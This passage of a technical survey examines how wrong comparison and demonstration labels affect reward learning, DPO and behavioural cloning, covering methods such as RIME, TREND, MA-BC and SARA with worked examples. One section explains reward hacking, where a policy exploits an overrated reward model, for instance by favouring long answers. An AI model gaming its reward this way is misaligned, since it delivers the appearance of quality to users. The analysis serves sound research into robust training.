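They conclude that feature-dependent noise is often harder to handle than random noise. Their results for PEBBLE suggest that this depends on the method. The next table counts how often feature-dependent noise led to a lower return than random noise at the same rate. It includes only the types of noise reported for both methods.

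| Method | Walking and running | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| RIME | 58 of 84 comparisons | 37 of 48 |
| PEBBLE | 48 of 84 comparisons | 12 of 48 |

With PEBBLE, the robot-arm policies usually did better under feature-dependent noise than under random errors. On the hammering task with 20 per cent of labels wrong, RIME scored 2,616 and PEBBLE 1,608 when the errors were random, but with similarity noise RIME scored 1,066 and PEBBLE 2,023. This is probably because RIME's filter removes many random errors, since a flipped label on an obvious pair is easy to spot, but misses errors on pairs that are hard for the reward model to rank.

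Individual comparisons are weak evidence, because returns often varied by hundreds of points between runs and several comparisons share each random-error result as a baseline. The hybrid of margin and magnitude noise still stood out with PEBBLE, where it was worse than random errors in 11 of 12 comparisons on the walking and running tasks. However, Li and colleagues tried several mixtures before choosing one for each task and flip rate, which may have made this noise look more harmful than a typical mixture would be.

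Mistakes about similar segments can be fairly harmless, because similar segments tend to have similar rewards and confusing them changes the learned reward very little. Li and colleagues saw this when they used vision-language models to label comparisons in a task where a cart has to balance a pole. Their smallest model got 46 per cent of the labels wrong, mostly for pairs of nearly identical images. The resulting policy scored −201, where higher is better, while a policy trained with random errors at the same rate scored −2,237. But when a larger model got 7 per cent of the labels wrong, its policy scored −158, worse than the −22 from random errors at that rate. The larger models had only one run each.

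In a harder task, where a robot arm pushes a ball into a goal, the machine teachers got 30 to 46 per cent of the labels wrong and no policy solved the task. One model chose the wrong image because it did not detect that the ball was already in the goal. An annotator who makes this mistake consistently will mislabel the segments that show success.

### Language models

Experiments with language models show the same slow decline followed by a steep one. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise posts and answer users. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy to fit the comparison labels without a separate reward model. They used a larger model to supply the correct labels and to measure how often the trained policy's answers beat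 the starting policy's.

When fewer than 30 per cent of the labels were flipped, each extra 10 percentage points of flipped labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly with 45 per cent of the labels flipped, but at 50 per cent it left the model worse than it was before training.

Gao and colleagues compared random flips with two other kinds of error. In one, the annotator is less consistent on pairs of similar quality. The other adds a random number to each answer's quality before the comparison. At the same flip rate, all three did about the same harm. None of these errors consistently favours a particular feature, so the result fits with the example of the misjudged routes. The random numbers are meant to represent a reward model's mistakes, but a real reward model often repeats its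 mistakes, for example by overrating every long answer.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, explain mathematically why noisy training can work so well. They study the share of new pairs that a model ranks wrongly after a limited amount of training with DPO or one of several related methods. In their simplified setting, the examples form two clusters on a high-dimensional sphere, with opposite answers preferred in each. If the clusters are far enough apart, the share of wrong rankings stays close to zero for flip rates up to

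1/2 − constant × ((2 + γ) / γ) × √(log N / N),

where N is the number of examples and γ is higher when the clusters are tighter. The last factor falls from 0.083 with 1,000 examples to 0.030 with 10,000, so more data brings the tolerable flip rate closer to one half. For loosely clustered data, the number of examples needed grows at least as 1/(1 − 2e)², apart from logarithmic factors, as in the simple calculation for a single pair.

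They tested this on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, flipping up to half the labels in two datasets of statements. One dataset was about wanting to remove safety precautions, and the other was about being willing to make acausal trades, which are deals between parties that cannot communicate. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the average internal representations of the two classes were 18.3 apart for the trade statements and 5.1 apart for the safety statements. Accuracy held up to a higher flip rate on the trade statements. The smaller model separated the classes less on both datasets and was also less robust, so the same wrong labels can harm one model more than another.

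Im and Li expect their theorem to hold when each example has its own error rate, with the average rate in place of e. In the example of the misjudged routes, the average was 7 per cent, yet the preference about length was reversed, so the extension holds only if the error rates are unrelated to the content of the pairs.

### How optimisation finds the errors

A reward model can rank almost every pair correctly and still train a bad policy, because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest. Suppose the model greatly overrates 1 per cent of possible behaviours. A random pair contains one of them only about 2 per cent of the time, so the flaw hardly affects a test on random pairs. But a policy that picks the highest-scoring of 100 random behaviours will choose an overrated one 63 per cent of the time, and almost always if it picks from 1,000. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation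 or reward hacking.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, attribute reward hacking partly to noisy and inconsistent labels and partly to neural networks' tendency to learn shortcuts. A reward model for a chatbot may learn to reward length, certain phrases or a particular style, which the policy can change more easily than the quality of its answers.

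A small bias in the labels can be enough to distort the learned reward. Suppose annotators judge four-fifths of the pairs correctly but choose the longer answer in the rest. If the longer answer is better half the time, about 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. Between two equally good answers, the longer one wins with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the reward model learns to give the extra length a reward of about 0.41, the log-odds of 0.6. If the learned reward keeps rising at the same rate with length, an answer that is longer than another by five times the usual difference gains about 2 points, as much as it would for a real improvement that annotators would recognise 88 per cent of the time. Random flips at the same 10 per cent rate would still leave equally good answers with equal rewards.

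Labels for the policy's new behaviour can expose some of these errors. If a robot discovers a trick that the reward model overrates, annotators who see the trick can reject it, and the model can learn from their answers. This works less well for the bias towards length, because the annotators who caused it will also prefer many of the new, longer answers.

### When the model of the person is wrong

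Feature-dependent noise and systematic planning mistakes violate the usual assumptions about how people compare segments and how they act, respectively. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, examine how much harm a slightly wrong assumption can do. They measure how wrong it is by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the person's actions under the true model to their probability under the assumed one.

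Their first theorem shows that, for any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, a person can differ from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount in every state and still have a true reward far from the inferred one. The squared error in the inferred reward is then more than half its largest possible value.

In one example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter θ determines whether they prefer high or low numbers. We see them choose 1 and infer that θ is close to 1. But θ could be close to 0 if the person has an irrational attraction to an extremely narrow range of numbers around 1. The range can be so narrow that the person would hardly ever choose a number in it, so their behaviour is almost the same as the assumed model's. Still, an observer who knew about the attraction would find the choice of 1 much easier to explain with a θ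 near 0.

Such a person is very contrived. The irrational attraction has to fall exactly on the actions in the dataset, and those actions are unlikely to occur in the first place. Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition that rules out sudden jumps. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameter, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Under this condition, for both the true and the assumed model,

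average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence.

This average covers only the situations the person reaches. Halving the error in the human model halves the bound, which gives a better guarantee.

The treasure hunter who underestimates the long route shows how gradual the damage can be. Suppose the true weight on treasure is again 0.5, the hunter chooses routes with probability proportional to exp(score), and we see enough trips to measure the frequencies. An observer who doesn't know about the false belief infers the following weights:

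| Steps the hunter expects on the long route | Inferred weight on treasure |
|---|---|
| 13 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 0.71 |

Only the largest misjudgement pushes the estimate past 0.67, where the best route changes.

The condition fails in some ordinary tasks. In a small grid world that Hong and colleagues describe, moving up is the best choice when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who moves up could have a parameter in either range, and a small error in the human model might shift the estimate from one range to the other. The theorem also assumes that a perfect human model would identify a single reward, which isn't possible with many datasets.

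In experiments with simulated people, Hong and colleagues found that the error in the inferred reward rose steadily with the error in the assumed model of their behaviour. The simulated people in three grid worlds underestimated how often their moves went astray or cared too little about later rewards. Those in a spacecraft-landing game misjudged the engines or were still learning. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real players of the landing game, who tended to crash because they did not allow for gravity. The inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate as the assumed model came closer to a policy that imitated these players.

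A gradual relationship still allows large errors when the assumed model is far from the truth. Experiments in *Human irrationality* (2021) compared observers who knew what kind of mistakes a simulated person made with observers who made the standard assumption that the person chose almost rationally. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the mistakes. In one grid world, a person who looked at most four steps ahead walked to a nearby reward because they couldn't see a more distant one. The observer with the standard assumption concluded that the nearby reward was worth almost as much as the distant one, or more.

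The constant c helps explain why errors about a rare feature are so harmful. It is small when changing a reward parameter has little effect on the data as a whole, as with a feature that matters in only a few pairs. In the example of the misjudged routes, the divergence between the real and assumed labels is about 0.91 in the affected pairs but averages only 0.09 over all pairs. The learned lead of the shorter route still changes from 2.20 to −0.66.

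## What do label errors do to imitation?

Behavioural cloning copies recorded actions directly, so there is no reward model in between to average out the errors. Three different faults in the data are often called noise:

- **Poor actions.** The treasure hunter knows the way but takes a wrong turn.
- **Wrong quality labels.** Someone marks a clumsy trip as expert, or an expert trip as clumsy.
- **Wrong preference labels.** A hunter who hates walking takes the short route perfectly, but the record attributes the trip to a hunter who loves treasure.

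Swapping the preference labels on two expert trips can harm imitation only if the hunters want different things. If they want the same thing, both trips are worth copying under either label. Checking the quality of the trips won't reveal a swap, because both hunters did well by their own standards.

### From swapped trips to mixed trips

Suppose the path to the treasure climbs ten slopes, each with a staircase and a ramp that meet again at the top. One hunter always takes the stairs and another always takes the ramps. Both supply the same number of trips, but someone has swapped the preference labels on 20 per cent of each hunter's trips.

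Eighty per cent of the trips labelled "stairs" come from the stairs hunter. A preference-conditioned policy that sees only the current state will therefore take the stairs with probability 0.8 at each slope, whatever it did at the slope before. It takes the stairs at all ten slopes with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, although no recorded trip mixed stairs and ramps. With 10 per cent of the labels swapped, this probability is 35 per cent, and with 5 per cent swapped it is 60 per cent.

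A policy with a memory of its earlier choices could avoid this. Having climbed one staircase would indicate that it was copying a stairs trip, so it would keep to the stairs. It would then complete 80 per cent of its trips as the stairs hunter would.

The clone's average return may still look normal. On a typical trip it takes eight staircases and two ramps, which is also the average for a policy that copies the stairs hunter on 80 per cent of its trips and the ramp hunter on the rest. If the rewards for each slope add up, the two policies earn the same average return.

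Wrong labels have more influence in places that only one hunter visits. Suppose only the ramp hunter sometimes detours to a lake. All the steps recorded there then come from ramp trips, including the few wrongly labelled "stairs". A clone told to imitate the stairs hunter will therefore copy the ramp hunter whenever it strays to the lake.

### When a mixture is worse than both demonstrators

Mixing does more harm when a choice at one place can undo a choice at another. For example, a hunter might be in a corridor with a chest at each end, ten steps apart. The west chest holds 10 units of gold and 8 of gems, and the east chest holds 8 of gold and 10 of gems. Each step carries a 2 per cent chance that the floor gives way and the hunter ends up with nothing. A hunter who wants only gold should walk west from any square, and one who wants only gems should walk east.

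Suppose the data contain the same number of steps from each hunter at every square. A clone trained on all the data without preference labels is equally likely to step west or east, so it wanders. The table shows average results for trips that start in the middle.

| Policy | Gold | Gems |
|---|---|---|
| Gold hunter | 9.0 | 7.2 |
| Gem hunter | 7.2 | 9.0 |
| Pick one hunter at random and copy them for the whole trip | 8.1 | 8.1 |
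| Clone without preference labels | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Clone asked for the gold hunter, 20% of labels swapped | 8.5 | 6.8 |

The clone without labels does worse than either hunter on both objectives. Even on a safe floor, it would need 25 steps on average to reach a chest, while the hunters need five. Swapping 20 per cent of the labels does much less damage here, because the clone still moves west on average and can correct a wrong step. The same error rate would do far more damage if a single wrong step led off a cliff.

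*Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, 2026) proves that cloning pooled data can fail however much data there is. In its example, an agent repeatedly chooses among three actions, which earn (1, 0), (0, 1) and about (0.83, 0.83) on two objectives. One expert always takes the first action and another always takes the second, so a clone of both earns (0.5, 0.5) on average. The third action, which neither expert used, beats the clone on both objectives. This failure is milder than the one in the corridor, because each expert beats the clone on only one objective.

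The paper also tests a Y-shaped maze with gold at the end of one arm and a gem at the end of the other. Every step in the stem carries a 10 per cent risk of a fatal fall. The pooled clone turns round and crosses the dangerous fork again, probably because the experts disagree inside the arms as well as at the fork. Trips start at random squares, so a gold expert who starts in the gem arm has to walk back through the fork. The paper attributes the clone's failure to the fork, which it describes as the only place where the experts disagree, but a disagreement there would only send the clone down one arm or the other.

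### Separating conflicts and pooling the rest

Training a separate clone for each expert avoids mixing but wastes data. The experts in the maze all walk up the stem the same way, so each clone could learn that part from everyone's trips. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues propose multi-output augmented behavioural cloning (MA-BC), which looks for states in which two experts took different actions. Each clone trains only on its own expert's data for those states and on everyone's data for the rest.

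If the experts are deterministic and each is the best for some trade-off, the clone's expected loss on any objective, compared with its expert, is at most

constant × (C × S / N + D / n).

S is the number of states where all the experts agree, and D is the number where they don't. N is the number of recorded steps from all experts together, and n is the number from the expert being copied. C is high if this expert often visits shared states that are rare in the pooled data. The constant depends only on the discount factor.

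Suppose ten experts supply 1,000 steps each, agree in 90 of 100 states and visit them equally often, so that C is 1. The bracket is then 90/10,000 + 10/1,000 = 0.019. Training a separate clone for each expert gives 100/1,000 = 0.1, about five times as high. The advantage disappears if the other experts never visit some of the shared states this expert needs.

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the loss of any offline method that returns one policy per expert. For each such method, there is a problem with two experts and two objectives where the loss is at least a constant fraction of MA-BC's upper bound, until the loss approaches its maximum. So no such method can do much better than MA-BC in the worst case.

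In tests on three grid worlds, the pooled clone never approached the Pareto front, the set of results where no policy can do better on one objective without doing worse on another. Separate clones did approach it, but MA-BC needed less data. With only five trajectories per expert in Deep Sea Treasure, MA-BC's clone of the time-saving expert copied some of the treasure expert's moves away from the nearest treasure, in places where the data did not yet show that the two experts disagreed. With 50 trajectories per expert, most of these mistakes disappeared.

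MA-BC relies on correct labels. On the ten slopes, a fifth of the trips labelled "stairs" would still be ramp trips, so the clone would again take the stairs with probability 0.8. Swapped labels are harmless only in states where the hunters agree.

A second version of the method ignores the labels and uses the consistency of each trip. It finds the states where the data contain more than one action, and links two state–action pairs from these states if they occur in the same trip. On the slopes, this links all the staircases together and all the ramps together, which gives two groups. We could then give each group the label that most of its trips have, which would undo the swaps.

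The probability of failing to link a group is at most (K − 1)(1 − p)^N, where K is the number of states with conflicting actions, N is the number of independent observations and p is the lowest chance that one observation supplies a needed link. With ten slopes (K = 10) and p = 1 per cent, the bound is about 6 per cent for 500 observations and 0.04 per cent for 1,000.

But a single mistake can make the method fail. If the stairs hunter takes one ramp by mistake, that trip links the two groups, and the method treats both hunters as one. Filtering by normalised returns tolerates mistakes better but depends on the units. In Multi-Objective Inverse Soft-Q Learning, the network that fills in missing preferences can also produce wrong preference labels.

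### Scores for a few demonstrations

If the demonstrators share an aim and differ only in skill, the learner just has to give good behaviour more weight. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) uses confidence scores, which estimate how likely each recorded step is to be optimal. Only a small portion of the data needs scores. One of the paper's two methods estimates the missing scores and then weights each step during imitation.

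By Bayes' rule, the right weight for a step is its confidence divided by the overall share of optimal steps. If 30 per cent of all steps are optimal, a step with a confidence of 0.9 gets a weight of 3, and one with a confidence of 0.1 gets a weight of one third. Wu and colleagues report that scoring a small portion of the demonstrations significantly improved imitation, in theory and in experiments.

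These scores can be hard to obtain. To compare its method with those of Wu and colleagues, *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) had to use each demonstrator's normalised reward instead. This requires knowing the reward, which imitation learning is supposed to do without.

### Comparisons that work only for clear differences

In a 2023 NeurIPS paper, Xin-Qiang Cai and colleagues studied a weaker kind of label. Their annotators can reliably compare two demonstrations only when one comes from an expert and the other doesn't. When two demonstrations are of similar quality, the annotators' answer contains no information.

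Suppose 20 per cent of the demonstrations are expert and we compare random pairs. Of the preferred demonstrations, 36 per cent are expert, compared with 4 per cent of the rejected ones. Neither pile is good enough to copy, but together they reveal what expert behaviour looks like. If we take three times the frequency of each action among the preferred demonstrations and subtract twice its frequency among the rejected ones, the non-expert part cancels (3 × 64% − 2 × 96% = 0) and the expert part adds up to 100 per cent. In general,

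expert = ((1 + α) × preferred − (1 − α) × rejected) / 2α,

where α is the share of expert demonstrations. If α is only 5 per cent, the multipliers rise from 3 and 2 to 10.5 and 9.5, and so do the effects of any chance fluctuations in the two piles. The calculation also needs α, which Cai and colleagues estimate when it is unknown. They combined the recovered distribution with GAIL and reported better results than with standard imitation.

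### Judging demonstrators by their data

Demonstrators' identities can provide two such piles without any comparisons. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) describes ILEED, a method that uses labels for who made each demonstration but not for how good it is. It learns a policy together with each demonstrator's level of expertise, which can vary from state to state. The paper reports a "large boost in performance" over other imitation methods.

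Later tests showed little benefit. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) recorded 5,000 steps from each of six simulated demonstrators per robot. Some steps came from a fully trained policy and the rest from an early version of it. The table shows average returns when only 5 to 15 per cent of each demonstrator's steps were good.

| Robot | Plain cloning | ILEED | GAIL, all steps | LEOS-IL | GAIL, good steps only |
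|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,473 | 1,377 | 1,440 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,754 | 3,768 | 3,163 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 28 | 34 | 37 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker2d | 437 | 605 | 738 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

ILEED performed about as well as plain cloning. It assumes that unskilled demonstrators act at random, but the unskilled demonstrators here followed a half-trained policy that made the same mistakes consistently.

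Pan and colleagues' method, LEOS-IL, earned two to seven times as much reward as plain cloning. When the share of good steps ranged from 10 to 90 per cent, it earned about 4 to 14 times as much. Unlike cloning and ILEED, LEOS-IL practises in the environment, but so does GAIL, which still did poorly on the full data. Pan and colleagues set the share of steps that LEOS-IL treats as good to the true average, which would be unknown in a real archive.

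LEOS-IL trains a network to predict which demonstrator produced each step. Suppose two demonstrators supply equal amounts of data, and 90 per cent of the first one's steps are good but only 10 per cent of the second one's are. A good step then comes from the first demonstrator nine times out of ten, so the predictions carry information about quality. The method alternates between scoring the steps and re-estimating each demonstrator's expertise.

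You can't tell from the data which of the two kinds of step is the good one, because swapping them fits the data equally well. In the same way, the hunter's behaviour fits a hunter who wants the exact opposite and plans to get the worst outcome. Pan and colleagues settled the question by asking an expert to check five steps, and found that checking one worked about as well.

The method would go wrong if the demonstrators had different aims. Given the stairs hunter and the ramp hunter, it could sort their steps perfectly but rate one hunter as fully expert and the other as fully incompetent. The person who checks the steps would decide which hunter got which rating. The resulting policy would be consistent, but it would ignore one hunter's preference.

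### Learning from trips to avoid

It may be easier to collect examples of what not to do, such as car accidents or chatbot answers that users have reported. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) uses a small number of such non-preferred trajectories, which earn a high return but break a safety limit, and a large unlabelled archive of both safe and unsafe trajectories.

SafeMIL compares groups of trajectories, called bags. If a share α of the archive is safe, a random bag of K trajectories contains at least one safe trajectory with probability 1 − (1 − α)^K, which is 94 per cent when α = 30 per cent and K = 8. SafeMIL uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train a network that assigns each step a cost, so that bags of non-preferred trajectories have a higher average cost than bags from the archive.

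The policy then clones the archive, weighting each trajectory by exp(−cost / β). If β is 2, a trajectory with a cost of 2 counts about seven times as much as one with a cost of 6. The median safety result was 3.7 times better than that of the best competing method. This figure doesn't measure the gain over plain cloning, because the best competitor was already designed to avoid unsafe behaviour.

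Averaging over bags should make SafeMIL tolerant of a few wrong labels, but it wouldn't help if the labels were systematically biased. If all the reported accidents happened at night, the network could learn to treat darkness as unsafe, and the policy would then copy mainly daytime driving.

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) uses the same kind of non-preferred trajectories but combines safety and reward in one objective. It learns a cost from how likely a behaviour is to be non-preferred, and maximises a lower bound on the reward while limiting that cost. It learns both the cost and the policy from recorded demonstrations, without reward or cost labels for individual steps.

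### Sorting an archive with a language model

*MisoDICE* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) starts without human labels. For each task, its archive contains 200 expert and 1,000 poor trajectories from simulated StarCraft battles, in which every unit is a separate agent. GPT-4o compares 2,000 random pairs, using information such as the units' health and positions. A preference-learning method then fits values to these comparisons, derives a reward for every step and ranks the trajectories by total reward. The top-ranked trajectories serve as expert data, and the final policy learns from them and the rest of the archive.

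Averaged over the 19 battle maps that Bui and colleagues report, the returns were:

| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| Cloning the whole archive | 6.9 |
| Cloning only the selected trajectories | 7.6 |
| Cloning with equal weight on both | 8.0 |
| MisoDICE | 9.7 |

Sorting the archive therefore accounts for at most 1.1 of the 2.8 points that MisoDICE gained over plain cloning. Most of the improvement came from its imitation algorithm, which weights steps by how expert they look and coordinates the agents' learning.

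The policies generally did best when the method selected about 200 trajectories, the true number of expert ones. Someone with a real archive would have to guess this number. GPT-4o struggled to judge simulated walking robots, so for those tasks Bui and colleagues replaced it with a rule that picks the trajectory with the higher true return.

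## Which training methods withstand noisy labels?

Every remedy for wrong comparison labels relies on an assumption about how the errors arise. The simplest is that each label flips with the same known probability e. Random flips then shrink every learned reward gap by a predictable amount, which a change to the training loss can correct.

### Correcting the loss

Write L(y) for the loss on a recorded label y, and L(not y) for the loss on its opposite. Loss correction replaces L(y) with

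[(1 − e)L(y) − eL(not y)] / (1 − 2e).

Suppose y is the correct label. We record y with probability 1 − e and its opposite with probability e, so the corrected loss averages

{(1 − e)[(1 − e)L(y) − eL(not y)] + e[(1 − e)L(not y) − eL(y)]} / (1 − 2e)

= [(1 − e)² − e²] L(y) / (1 − 2e) = L(y).

The last step holds because (1 − e)² − e² equals 1 − 2e. So on average, noisy labels with the corrected loss have the same effect as correct labels with the ordinary loss. For a pair with a predicted lead of 3, the ordinary loss is 0.05 for the correct label and 3.05 for the reversed one. With e = 0.2, the corrected losses are −0.95 and 4.05. Their average, weighted 80 to 20, is 0.05, which matches the ordinary loss for the correct label.

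*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applies this correction to direct preference optimisation (DPO) and discusses two alternatives. One builds label flips into the predicted probabilities, as Christiano and colleagues did when they assumed that 10 per cent of answers were random. The other, label smoothing, uses the loss (1 − e)L(y) + eL(not y), which treats every label as slightly doubtful.

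Chowdhury and colleagues call both alternatives biased, because neither loss averages to the clean one. The bias matters much more for label smoothing. Suppose the annotator prefers segment A with probability 0.9, a lead of 2.20, and a fifth of the labels flip. With unlimited labels, the four losses lead to these results:

| Loss | Learned lead |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.05 |
| Label smoothing | 0.59 |
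| Flips built into the prediction | 2.20 |
| Corrected | 2.20 |

Label noise shrinks the correct label's average lead over the wrong one, and label smoothing shrinks it further. Smoothing can still help with a small dataset, since it discourages the network from becoming very confident about any one label.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested their corrected loss on generating film reviews with a given sentiment and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. They report that ordinary training got much worse at high flip rates, and that the corrected loss degraded less than ordinary training or label smoothing.

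The correction is right only on average, and individual losses vary more as e approaches one half. For the pair with a lead of 3, the standard deviation of the corrected loss is 2 at a flip rate of 20 per cent, 7 at 40 per cent and 15 at 45 per cent. Multiplying the loss by 1 − 2e keeps the variance bounded without changing the best policy, but it shrinks the useful signal too. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the trained policy's average reward falls short of the best policy's by at most

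constant × √(d / n) / (1 − 2e),

where d is the number of policy parameters and n the number of comparisons. The number of comparisons needed therefore still grows as 1/(1 − 2e)², so the correction doesn't save any labels.

The proof assumes a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features. A more flexible network could overfit to wrong labels. The corrected loss equals the ordinary loss minus e / (1 − 2e) times the predicted lead of the recorded winner, so it keeps falling as the network grows more confident in the recorded label. Conflicting labels on similar pairs normally limit this confidence, but a network that memorises each pair separately can lower its loss indefinitely, even on wrong labels.

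### A misjudged flip rate

If we assume a flip rate of a when the true one is e, the same algebra gives

learned probability − 1/2 = (p − 1/2) × (1 − 2e) / (1 − 2a),

where p is the annotator's true probability of preferring A. For p = 0.9 and a true flip rate of 20 per cent, the results are:

| Assumed flip rate | Learned probability | Learned lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.39 |
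| 20% | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 25% | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| 30% | approaches 1 | grows without limit |

Underestimating the noise rate leaves some of the shrinkage uncorrected. Overestimating it is more dangerous, because a guess of 30 per cent already turns a strong preference into an absolute one.

Chowdhury and colleagues treat the rate as known in their theory, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation, testing several values on held-out data. Tuning is difficult if the held-out labels are noisy too. Under the ordinary loss, the best prediction for the pair above is 0.74, the frequency in the noisy labels, so cross-validation would lead to no correction. Counting correctly ranked pairs doesn't help much, because with enough data every assumed rate below one half gives the same ranking. Tuning on a small set of carefully checked labels would work better.

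Correcting for the average error rate can make results worse when the errors are systematic, even if that rate is accurate. In the earlier example of the misjudged routes, correcting for the average flip rate of 7 per cent raises the longer route's false lead from 0.66 to 0.78.

### Dropping labels that fit badly

Sample selection assumes that wrong labels are harder to fit than correct ones. A network first learns patterns that many labels share, and a randomly flipped label usually contradicts them.

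*RIME* (2024) adds a filter to PEBBLE. The filter compares each label with the reward model's prediction, then keeps labels that roughly agree, ignores doubtful ones and reverses those that strongly disagree. An offline version that *PrefMoE* uses for comparison reverses a label only if the reward models give it a probability below about 1 in 1,000. Since an untrained reward model would filter badly, RIME pre-trains it while the robot explores, before any labels arrive.

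Such a filter can find errors only in pairs where the model predicts a large lead for one option. When the predicted lead is only 0.1, the loss is 0.64 for a correct label and 0.74 for a reversed one, which are hard to tell apart.

A model that chooses its own training labels may reinforce its own mistakes, as with pseudo-labels. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains three reward models that choose labels for one another. In each batch, the first model picks the 60 per cent of labels with the lowest loss and passes them to the second, which trains on them. The second does the same for the third, and the third for the first. The models start from different random weights and see the data in a different order, so their mistakes should differ.

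Huang and colleagues tested this on three robot-arm tasks with 20 to 40 per cent of labels flipped at random. The robot also received one expert demonstration for pressing a button, two for opening a drawer and three for hammering. It learned to imitate these before practising and kept training on them afterwards. With 40 per cent of labels wrong, it succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on every task. PEBBLE and RIME did worse even with the same demonstrations.

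The demonstrations account for much of this result. On the button task with 40 per cent of labels wrong, PEBBLE failed completely, and selecting labels with three models raised the success rate to about 40 per cent. Adding one demonstration raised the rate to about 90 per cent. An expert demonstration is clean information from another source, so the final figure doesn't measure how well the selection alone withstands noise.

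On the hammering task with 40 per cent errors, selection raised the share of correct labels from 60 to about 80 per cent. Of every 100 labels, the method therefore kept 48 correct and 12 wrong ones, and discarded 12 correct and 28 wrong ones. By the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule, the original 100 labels were worth about 4 correct ones, while the 60 it kept were worth about 22, if the remaining errors were random. When each model chose its own labels, the robot did better than with PEBBLE but worse than when the models chose for one another.

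Huang and colleagues also used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model, as the annotator. On the drawer task, 36.4 per cent of its labels were wrong. An earlier method that trains directly on machine labels succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, or 40 per cent with one demonstration, while TREND succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. TREND normally uses two demonstrations on this task, so the second demonstration may explain part of the gap. On the other two tasks, up to half of the machine labels were wrong and both methods performed poorly.

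### Does filtering beat not filtering?

Li and colleagues compared feature-dependent noise with random flips and ran RIME and PEBBLE on the same simulated robots. The table shows average returns with random flips, the kind of error RIME's filter should handle best.

| Robot | Method | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | RIME | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
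| Walker | PEBBLE | 864 | 563 | 535 | 127 |
| HalfCheetah | RIME | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| HalfCheetah | PEBBLE | 635 | 584 | 466 | 234 |
| Quadruped | RIME | 575 | 328 | 313 | 102 |
| Quadruped | PEBBLE | 268 | 175 | 130 | 98 |

The filter roughly doubled the return on the Quadruped until the flip rate reached 40 per cent. Neither method was consistently ahead on the other two robots, and RIME's returns on the Walker often varied by 100 points or more between runs.

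Li and colleagues then compared RIME with three methods without a filter, across eight kinds of noise. At least one of the three beat RIME in 94 per cent of cases on the HalfCheetah, 63 per cent on the Walker and 56 per cent on the Quadruped. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that filters fail on feature-dependent noise. But if all four methods were equally good, RIME would miss first place 75 per cent of the time. By that standard, RIME did better than the average method on the Walker and Quadruped, and worse on the HalfCheetah.

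One of the eight kinds of noise was designed to defeat RIME by flipping only labels that its filter would accept. On HalfCheetah with 40 per cent of labels wrong, it reduced the return to 26, compared with 309 for random flips. On Walker, however, it did less harm than random flips at every error rate. Li and colleagues did not test TREND because its code was not public, so its performance with their kinds of noise is unknown.

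### Rewarding resemblance to preferred behaviour

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) introduces SARA, a method that reduces the influence of individual comparisons. SARA splits the labelled pairs into a set of preferred trajectories and a set of rejected ones, and discards the pairings. One network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers. A second network combines the lists from random halves of each set into one summary per half. Training makes the two summaries of the preferred set similar to each other and different from those of the rejected set.

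After training, a single summary represents all the preferred trajectories. The reward at each step is the cosine similarity between this summary and the robot's trajectory so far. A few trajectories wrongly labelled as preferred should have little effect, because they share few features with the rest.

Rajaram and colleagues used six offline datasets of hopping and walking robots and a robot arm in a kitchen, each with 100 to 500 labelled pairs. They flipped up to 40 per cent of the labels, on top of any mistakes the original annotators had made. One baseline was Preference Transformer, the reward model that can weight some steps more than others. Another was the same model with a filter that drops up to 30 per cent of the labels, those with the highest loss. DPPO, the third, trains a policy without a reward model. These are the average scores over the six datasets:

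| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARA | 78 | 78 | 78 | 71 |
| Preference Transformer | 77 | 77 | 67 | 61 |
| Preference Transformer with filter | 75 | 74 | 71 | 64 |
| DPPO | 70 | 68 | 55 | 52 |

SARA's average score didn't fall until more than a fifth of the labels were flipped. In the table, filtering lowered the average score slightly when there were few added errors and raised it by 3 or 4 points when there were many. Rajaram and colleagues describe the filter as a significant improvement, but its average gain across all four error rates was less than 1 point.

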